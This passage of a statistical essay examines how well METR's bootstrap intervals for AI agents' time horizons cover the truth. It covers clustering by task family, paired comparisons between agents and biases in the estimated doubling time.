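Merging nearly cancels the overcounting in families of three, but only because of the numbers chosen. It doesn't help with single-task families, which have little overcounting to cancel and include all the RE-Bench problems on which the strongest agents' horizons depend. A safe procedure would draw whole families and give each copy a new name before calculating the weights.

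### Coverage with few families

Even a correctly designed bootstrap gives intervals that are too short when there are few clusters. One cause is the factor (F − 1)/F in the variance. A more important cause is that the estimated spread between families is uncertain, and a percentile interval doesn't account for this. (For a simple average, statisticians account for it by using the t distribution instead of the normal.) The table below gives the approximate coverage of 95% intervals for families of three with the running example's variances, if family averages are normally distributed and repeated families count separately.

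| Number of families | Drawing whole families | Drawing families, tasks and runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 96% |
| 40 | 94% | 97% |

The two errors roughly offset each other when there are 10 or 20 families, which partly justifies METR's procedure, but overcounting is the larger error when there are 40 or more.

Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller wrote in a 2015 guide for economists that "few" clusters can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50, even if the clusters are about equal in size. More are needed if the sizes are unequal. In a 2023 guide, James MacKinnon, Morten Nielsen and Matthew Webb advise analysts to examine how much each cluster influences the result instead of relying on a count. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, but one of them, Django, supplies 46% of the issues. If an analyst resampled the repositories,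 Django would be missing from 35% of the resamples and would appear two or more times in many others, so the resampled scores would depend mostly on how often Django came up.

METR's suite has 79 families, but most of them contribute little to any one agent's horizon. The width of the published intervals gives a rough idea of how many matter. An interval that extends a factor of two in each direction corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, this is 0.31 in log-odds, or about 8 percentage points of success at the horizon. In the running example, about 15 three-task families, all at the horizon, would give the same precision. In practice, more families contribute a little each, so 15 isn't a literal count, but it suggests that METR's intervals belong nearer to the few-cluster end of the table than one would expect from 79 families.

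The number is probably lower for the strongest agents. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, so at most 31 families contain one. The five RE-Bench families also influence Opus 4.6's horizon in the way MacKinnon and colleagues warn about. A normal approximation is also poor here, because the agent succeeds at almost all short tasks and the result depends on a handful of long tasks that it either always passes or always fails.

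Dependence between families also shortens the intervals, because the bootstrap draws families independently. Suppose each topic, such as cybersecurity or machine learning, contains ten families. A correlation of only 0.035 between the averages of families in the same topic would add about 31% to the true variance, enough to cancel the margin from overcounting in the running example. At a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error would be 38% larger than the one calculated from whole families, and METR's three-level interval would be about 17% too narrow. Resampling topics would not solve the problem, because Kwa and colleagues describe HCAST as covering four areas, and four clusters are too few for any bootstrap.

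### Simulated coverage on small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulating benchmarks whose true success rates they knew. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual interval of an average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They calculated several kinds of interval for each dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. They used 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval and repeated every experiment five times.

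With independent questions, both the usual interval and the bootstrap interval contained the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. One reason is that the interval has zero width when an agent gets every question right or every one wrong. The bootstrap has the same problem, because a dataset without failures can't produce a resample with one. If an agent passed all eight runs of every long task in METR's suite, no resample would contain a failure on a long task.

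The experiment with clustered questions is closer to METR's case. Each simulated benchmark had an overall success rate θ, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. Each cluster then had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. Results on two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of 1/(1 + d), which averages 0.6 over the values of d in the simulation. Bowyer and colleagues compared the usual interval, the bootstrap and a Bayesian interval, each with and without an adjustment for clustering. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends gave intervals with too little coverage on the smaller benchmarks.

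This is good evidence against the simpler intervals but weaker evidence for the Bayesian one, because the Bayesian model had the same structure as the simulation and its priors for θ and d were the distributions that had generated them. A 95% Bayesian interval must then contain the true value in 95% of datasets on average, apart from numerical error. When Bowyer and colleagues drew success rates from other distributions but kept the uniform prior, this coverage was no longer guaranteed, though it generally remained at least as good as the usual interval's. They give no minimum number of questions for the usual interval because that number depends on the benchmark.

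Their clusters are also more strongly correlated than METR's families are likely to be, and they estimate an average success rate rather than a point on a curve. The problem of small numbers still applies, because the strongest agents' horizons depend on few families. A Bayesian model like the one Luettgau and colleagues fit would help by including the uncertainty about the variances in the interval. For a horizon, though, it would also need a prior for the slope, and with so few long tasks that prior would strongly affect the upper end of the interval. An analyst should therefore publish such intervals under several priors.

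### What the interval assumes and leaves out

A family bootstrap assumes that the families are a random sample from a larger population. In 2023, Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge argued that the decision to adjust for clustering should depend on how the data came about, not only on whether results within clusters are correlated. If the data include every cluster of interest, the standard error need not allow for the choice of clusters. Someone who wants to know only how an agent does on METR's 79 families can therefore resample runs alone, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points in the running example. Most readers want to generalise to other software tasks, so they must treat the families as a sample.

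The tasks are only loosely a sample. METR acknowledges that the distribution behind the suite is not well defined, and says it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. If that makes the tasks unusually hard or easy for their length, every resample has the same bias, and the interval doesn't widen to reflect it. The interval is best read as how much the estimate would vary if METR built another suite of the same size in the same way.

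METR lists errors in human times as a source of uncertainty that its model leaves out, but the bootstrap includes part of it. Each resampled task keeps its recorded length, including any error. A task with a badly overestimated length looks too easy for that length, which adds to the variation between tasks, and resampling tasks reproduces that variation. Timing errors also bias the fitted curve in the same way in every resample, so the interval does not account for their effect on its centre.

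ErnestScribbler found that intervals widen by 14% when timing uncertainty is included. That increase may therefore include some of the uncertainty twice, if the method adds new errors to times that already contain the old ones. An error shared by all the human times is a bigger concern, and resampling tasks would not reveal it. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for such an error, which is about as far as the interval itself extends for most agents.

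The interval also assumes that the logistic curve is correct. METR's tests of other curves lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and METR reports that estimates from reasonable choices generally stay within the intervals. Combining several choices can move an estimate slightly outside. Opus 4.6's interval starts at about 5 hours 18 minutes. When METR used only the private tasks, corrected for timing noise and fitted a curve that never reaches certain success, the horizon was 5 hours 9 minutes. With a Weibull curve, it was 5 hours 13 minutes. These estimates depend on a very uncertain noise correction and are only a few minutes below the interval, so they don't discredit it. But they show that an interval based on sampling error can be too narrow to cover other sources of error as well. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve also gives some agents with short horizons estimates outside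 METR's intervals.

### Measuring coverage for METR's design

Formulas for averages are only a rough guide to how these errors combine for a time horizon. A simulation could measure the coverage of METR's intervals directly, much as Bowyer and colleagues did for success rates.

1. Choose a true success curve for an imaginary agent, along with standard deviations for the family, task and agent-specific effects. A hierarchical model fitted to METR's data would supply plausible values.
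2. Calculate the true horizon by averaging the success curve over those effects, because METR's fit estimates the marginal curve.
3. Build an artificial suite by drawing 79 families from METR's list with replacement, keeping each family's size and task lengths but giving every copy new effects. Redrawing the families lets the number of long tasks vary, as it would if METR built another suite.
4. Simulate eight runs per task and apply METR's whole procedure, including the weights and the three-level bootstrap.
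5. Record whether the interval contains the true horizon, and if not, on which side it misses.
6. Repeat for 2,000 artificial suites.

With 2,000 suites, the estimated coverage would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish 95% from 93%. The check in Chandrahas's library uses 200 trials, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. That is adequate for catching programming mistakes but not for detecting a small shortfall in coverage. At 1,000 resamples per suite, the simulation requires two million logistic fits, about seven times as many as METR's full analysis. Each fit has only two coefficients, so the computing time would be modest.

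The most informative comparison would be between an agent with a one-hour horizon and one with a 16-hour horizon, because an interval could have good coverage for the first and poor coverage for the second, even with the same suite and procedure. For each agent, the analyst should also compare whole-family resampling with the three-level version, and separate copies with merged ones. The analyst should count intervals that are too low separately from those that are too high. An interval that is too low 5% of the time and never too high has 95% coverage, but all its misses would understate how capable an agent might be.

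The simulation should then include faults that a bootstrap doesn't account for. The analyst could add a shared effect for each topic, random errors in the human times, or a true curve that flattens between 2 and 30 minutes, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found. Adding these one at a time would show which reduces coverage most. Timing errors or fitting the wrong curve may centre the interval on the wrong value. More families would then make coverage worse, because the interval would shrink around that value.

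## Comparing agents and trends measured on the same tasks

Most readers of METR's chart want to know which of two agents is ahead, or how fast horizons are growing. Both questions concern differences between horizons, which can be more certain than the horizons themselves because the agents attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error from task selection. If the long tasks happen to be easy for their length, every strong agent's horizon comes out too high, but the ratio between two of them changes much less.

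### What two agents' results have in common

Across tasks, two agents' success rates have an average correlation of just over 0.7, much of it due to task length. To remove the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues calculated an excess success rate for each agent on each task:

excess = (observed rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate

An agent's predicted success rate on a task is the value of its own fitted curve at that task's length. If the curve predicts 40% and the agent succeeds in 60% of its runs, the excess is (60 − 40)/40 = +0.5. The correlation between the excess rates of two agents averaged 0.38 across pairs.

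The prediction already accounts for the task's length and the agent's ability, so these can't explain the correlation. Luck in individual runs can't explain it either, because each agent's runs are separate. Something else about the tasks must therefore affect several agents alike, and the shared terms δ and u in the decomposition represent this effect. Some of the 0.38 could also come from similarities between models by the same developer.

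Dividing by the predicted rate gives a few tasks a lot of influence. An agent that succeeds half the time where its curve predicts 5% has an excess of +9, while one that always succeeds where its curve predicts 50% has an excess of only +1. A few long tasks that several agents unexpectedly solved could therefore account for much of the correlation. Dividing instead by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted rate, would reduce the first excess to about 2 and leave the second at 1.

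### The standard error of a difference

For two agents A and B, Miller recommends the paired standard error:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

For horizons, r is the correlation between the two estimation errors. Suppose one agent's horizon is twice another's, and each has a standard error of 0.5 doublings (log2 units).

| Correlation of errors, r | SE of the gap (doublings) | One doubling, in standard errors | Smallest ratio that differs from 1 at the 5% level |
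|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time if the errors were unrelated, but only 1% of the time if their correlation were 0.7.

Miller gives an example in which two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The 1/9 is an arithmetic slip; Miller's formula gives 1/12, so pairing halves the variance.

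The 0.7 in the table is a different quantity from the 0.7 correlation that Kwa and colleagues found between success rates. Most of their correlation reflects task length, which the fitted curve already accounts for, so that part doesn't cause errors in the horizons. The 0.38 is closer to what the formula needs, but it describes single tasks, whereas an error in a horizon combines many tasks. How strongly these errors correlate between agents depends on whether the shared difficulty lies in task families or in individual tasks.

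The running example, with 80 families, three tasks per family and eight runs per task, shows how much this matters. Both columns below have the same total variances as before and the same correlation between two agents' success rates.

| | Sharing mostly by family | Sharing only by task |
|---|---|---|
| Family variance common to both agents (of 0.05) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Task variance common to both agents (of 0.10) | 0.03 | 0.08 |
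| Correlation of success rates across tasks | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Correlation of errors in the average success rate | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| SE of the difference (percentage points) | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Without pairing, the standard error would be 4.7 points in both columns. Family effects don't average out as well as task effects do, so they account for more of each agent's error. Most of the error cancels in the difference between agents if they share the family effects, but each agent's own strengths in particular families (γ in the earlier models) remain.

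An analyst can avoid estimating r by working with differences from the start. For average scores, Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and then computes the clustered standard error of these differences:

SE = (1/n) √[Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)]

Here dᵢ is the difference on question i, d̄ is the average difference, and the sum covers all pairs of questions in the same cluster, including each question with itself. If a family is equally hard for both agents, its differences are close to the average and add little to the sum.

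### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Checking whether two agents' published intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a statistically significant difference between them. In the example, agents with horizons of 2 and 4 hours would have overlapping 95% intervals of 1.0 to 3.9 hours and 2.0 to 7.9 hours. But at an error correlation of 0.7, the interval for the ratio of the horizons would be 1.2 to 3.4, which excludes a ratio of 1.

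The overlap check is too strict even when the errors are unrelated. It requires a gap as large as the two margins of error combined, here 1.96 doublings. Independent errors partly offset each other, so a gap of 1.39 doublings is enough for significance at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.7 lowers this to 0.76. Two intervals of this kind that don't overlap still show that the agents differ, provided the errors are not negatively correlated.

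Cotra gives the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as about 5 and 12 hours. On the current suite, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval is 2.3 times its estimate, or about 11.5 hours, while the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.3 hours. The intervals overlap widely, but the overlap doesn't show that the agents are equally capable.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks does not necessarily cancel most of the error. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to just over 7 hours. If Opus 4.5's horizon changed by no more than the 10% typical of other agents, the ratio of Opus 4.6's horizon to Opus 4.5's falls from 2.4 to between 1.3 and 1.6. The choice of tasks affected one agent much more than the other, so pairing would not remove that part of the uncertainty.

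Pairing also can't make up for a lack of tasks that separate two agents. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and a task that both agents always solve provides almost no evidence about which is better.

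### Drawing the same families for every agent

A comparison of two horizons needs a bootstrap in which both agents face the same resampled suite:

1. Draw 79 families with replacement, once, and use that list for every agent.
2. Keep each agent's own runs on the tasks in those families.
3. Fit a curve to each agent's results and read off the horizons.
4. Record the ratio of the two horizons, or the doubling time if the aim is a trend.
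5. Repeat many times and take percentiles of the recorded values.

Suppose one resample contains easy long tasks and gives horizons of 2.9 hours for the first agent and 5.6 for the second. Another contains hard long tasks and gives 1.4 and 3.0 hours. Within each resample, the second agent's horizon is about twice the first's. Taking the two horizons from different resamples would compare the agents on different tasks, and the ratio would be either 1.0 (3.0/2.9) or 4.0 (5.6/1.4).

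METR bootstraps each agent separately, so its published intervals don't allow a properly paired comparison. Subtracting one agent's resampled horizons from another's treats their errors as unrelated, which makes the interval for the difference too wide if the errors are positively correlated. That correlation can't be calculated from the published endpoints.

METR could apply this remedy without extra curve fits by reusing one list of drawn families for all agents and still fitting each agent separately. However, the agents must have attempted the same tasks, which isn't always the case. For example, GPT-2 could not run in the software that Kwa and colleagues used for longer tasks, so they scored it zero on all of them.

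### The growth trend

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They were more confident in this slope than in any single horizon because the agents share much of their error.

The slope also matters more for forecasts than the starting horizon does. The projected date for agents to reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, starts from o1's 39 minutes and assumes about eight doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half the estimate, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

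An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found, for example, that 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Similarly, they found that agents do worse on messy tasks, but that success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the less messy tasks.

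Chance in which tasks were selected affects agents less uniformly, because a task mainly affects the estimates for agents with horizons near its length. Suppose tasks are spread evenly across lengths on a log scale, all agents have METR's average slope, and a task that is unexpectedly hard or easy is equally so for every agent. The correlation between two agents' errors is then 0.97 if their horizons differ by a factor of 2, 0.58 for a factor of 16, and 0.14 for a factor of 256. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, so their errors would be almost uncorrelated.

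The next table shows how this affects a trend, assuming six agents released a year apart, a true doubling time of 207 days, and a standard error of half a doubling for each horizon.

| How agents share errors | SE of the slope (doublings per year) | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.12 | 183 to 239 days |
| Equally, with a correlation of 0.7 between any two | 0.07 | 193 to 223 days |
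| Mostly with agents of similar ability | 0.14 | 179 to 245 days |

In the last row, the correlation falls from 0.63 for agents a year apart to 0.07 for agents five years apart. Errors shared in this way make the trend slightly less certain than independent errors would, because the estimates for the newest agents can all be too high together while those for the oldest are not. The shared errors still help when comparing two agents of similar ability.

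Kwa and colleagues are therefore right to trust the slope more than any one horizon, but shared error may not be the main reason. GPT-2 and o3 are almost 12 doublings apart, so an error of one doubling in either agent's horizon changes the measured growth by less than a tenth. The earliest agents have an extra source of error, because GPT-2's horizon depends on the atomic actions, which form only five families.

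Growth has since sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The interval from the 2025 paper doesn't apply to this estimate, which covers different agents and tasks. As a rough guide, six agents released six months apart, with errors like those in the last row of the table, would give an interval of about 3.1 to 4.3 months. The true interval could be wider, since the strongest agents' horizons have standard errors above half a doubling.

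Such an interval also assumes that growth is exponential. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves that describe the existing data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Resampling tasks cannot show which curve is right. Kwa and colleagues also resampled the agents in their forecast, which shows how much the result depends on which models were released and tested.

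### Errors that change with task length

Shared errors affect the estimated doubling time when they are larger for some task lengths than for others. Because horizons have grown over time, errors confined to long tasks mainly affect the horizon estimates of newer agents, and those confined to short tasks mainly affect older agents' estimates.

| Source of error | Effect on horizons | Effect on the measured doubling time |
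|---|---|---|
| Every human time is twice too long | All doubled | None |
| METR's penalty on the slope, before March 2026 | Weak agents too low, strong agents too high | Too short |
| The longest tasks have overestimated times | Recent agents too high | Too short |
| METR excludes failed human attempts, which are more common on long tasks | Recent agents too low by more than earlier ones | Too long |
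| Stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks | Recent agents too low | Too long |

ErnestScribbler could not test the last of these and asked METR for the necessary data. If this factor made a 32-hour task look like a 16-hour one while leaving 15-minute tasks unchanged, seven doublings of progress would appear as six, and the measured doubling time would be 17% too long.

Such an effect can be large on SWE-bench Verified, where underestimated times for the easiest issues lower the horizons of weak agents most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The gap between the two agents was therefore 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and almost 6 on SWE-bench Verified. Accordingly, Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, around 70 days, compared with 143 days for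 2024 models on METR's tasks.

Changing the suite can have a similar effect. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose and the estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell. GPT-5's lead over them grew by 1.3 and 1.9 doublings, although none of the models had changed. METR did not re-estimate the pre-2023 models on the new suite, and warns that growth rates from the two suites are not directly comparable over the whole period. A chart that takes old agents from one suite and new agents from another includes the full difference in luck between the two suites' task selections.

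The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 raise the same issue. Suppose they made the newest agents' measured horizons twice as long as the true ones but left those from two years earlier unchanged. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the trend would show 6.7 doublings over those two years, but the true number would be 5.7 and the true doubling time 4.2 months. METR could check for this by testing several older agents on the new tasks and several new agents on the old ones, then estimating the trend from the tasks that both groups attempted.

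Even on one suite, equal ratios of horizons don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. For such comparisons, they suggest plotting each agent's estimated ability, the constant α in its log-odds of success, without converting it to human time. The difference in α between two agents is the gap in their log-odds of success on every task. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the regression with a shared slope, so METR's chart may track general ability on the suite better than it tracks the human time at which each agent succeeds half the time.
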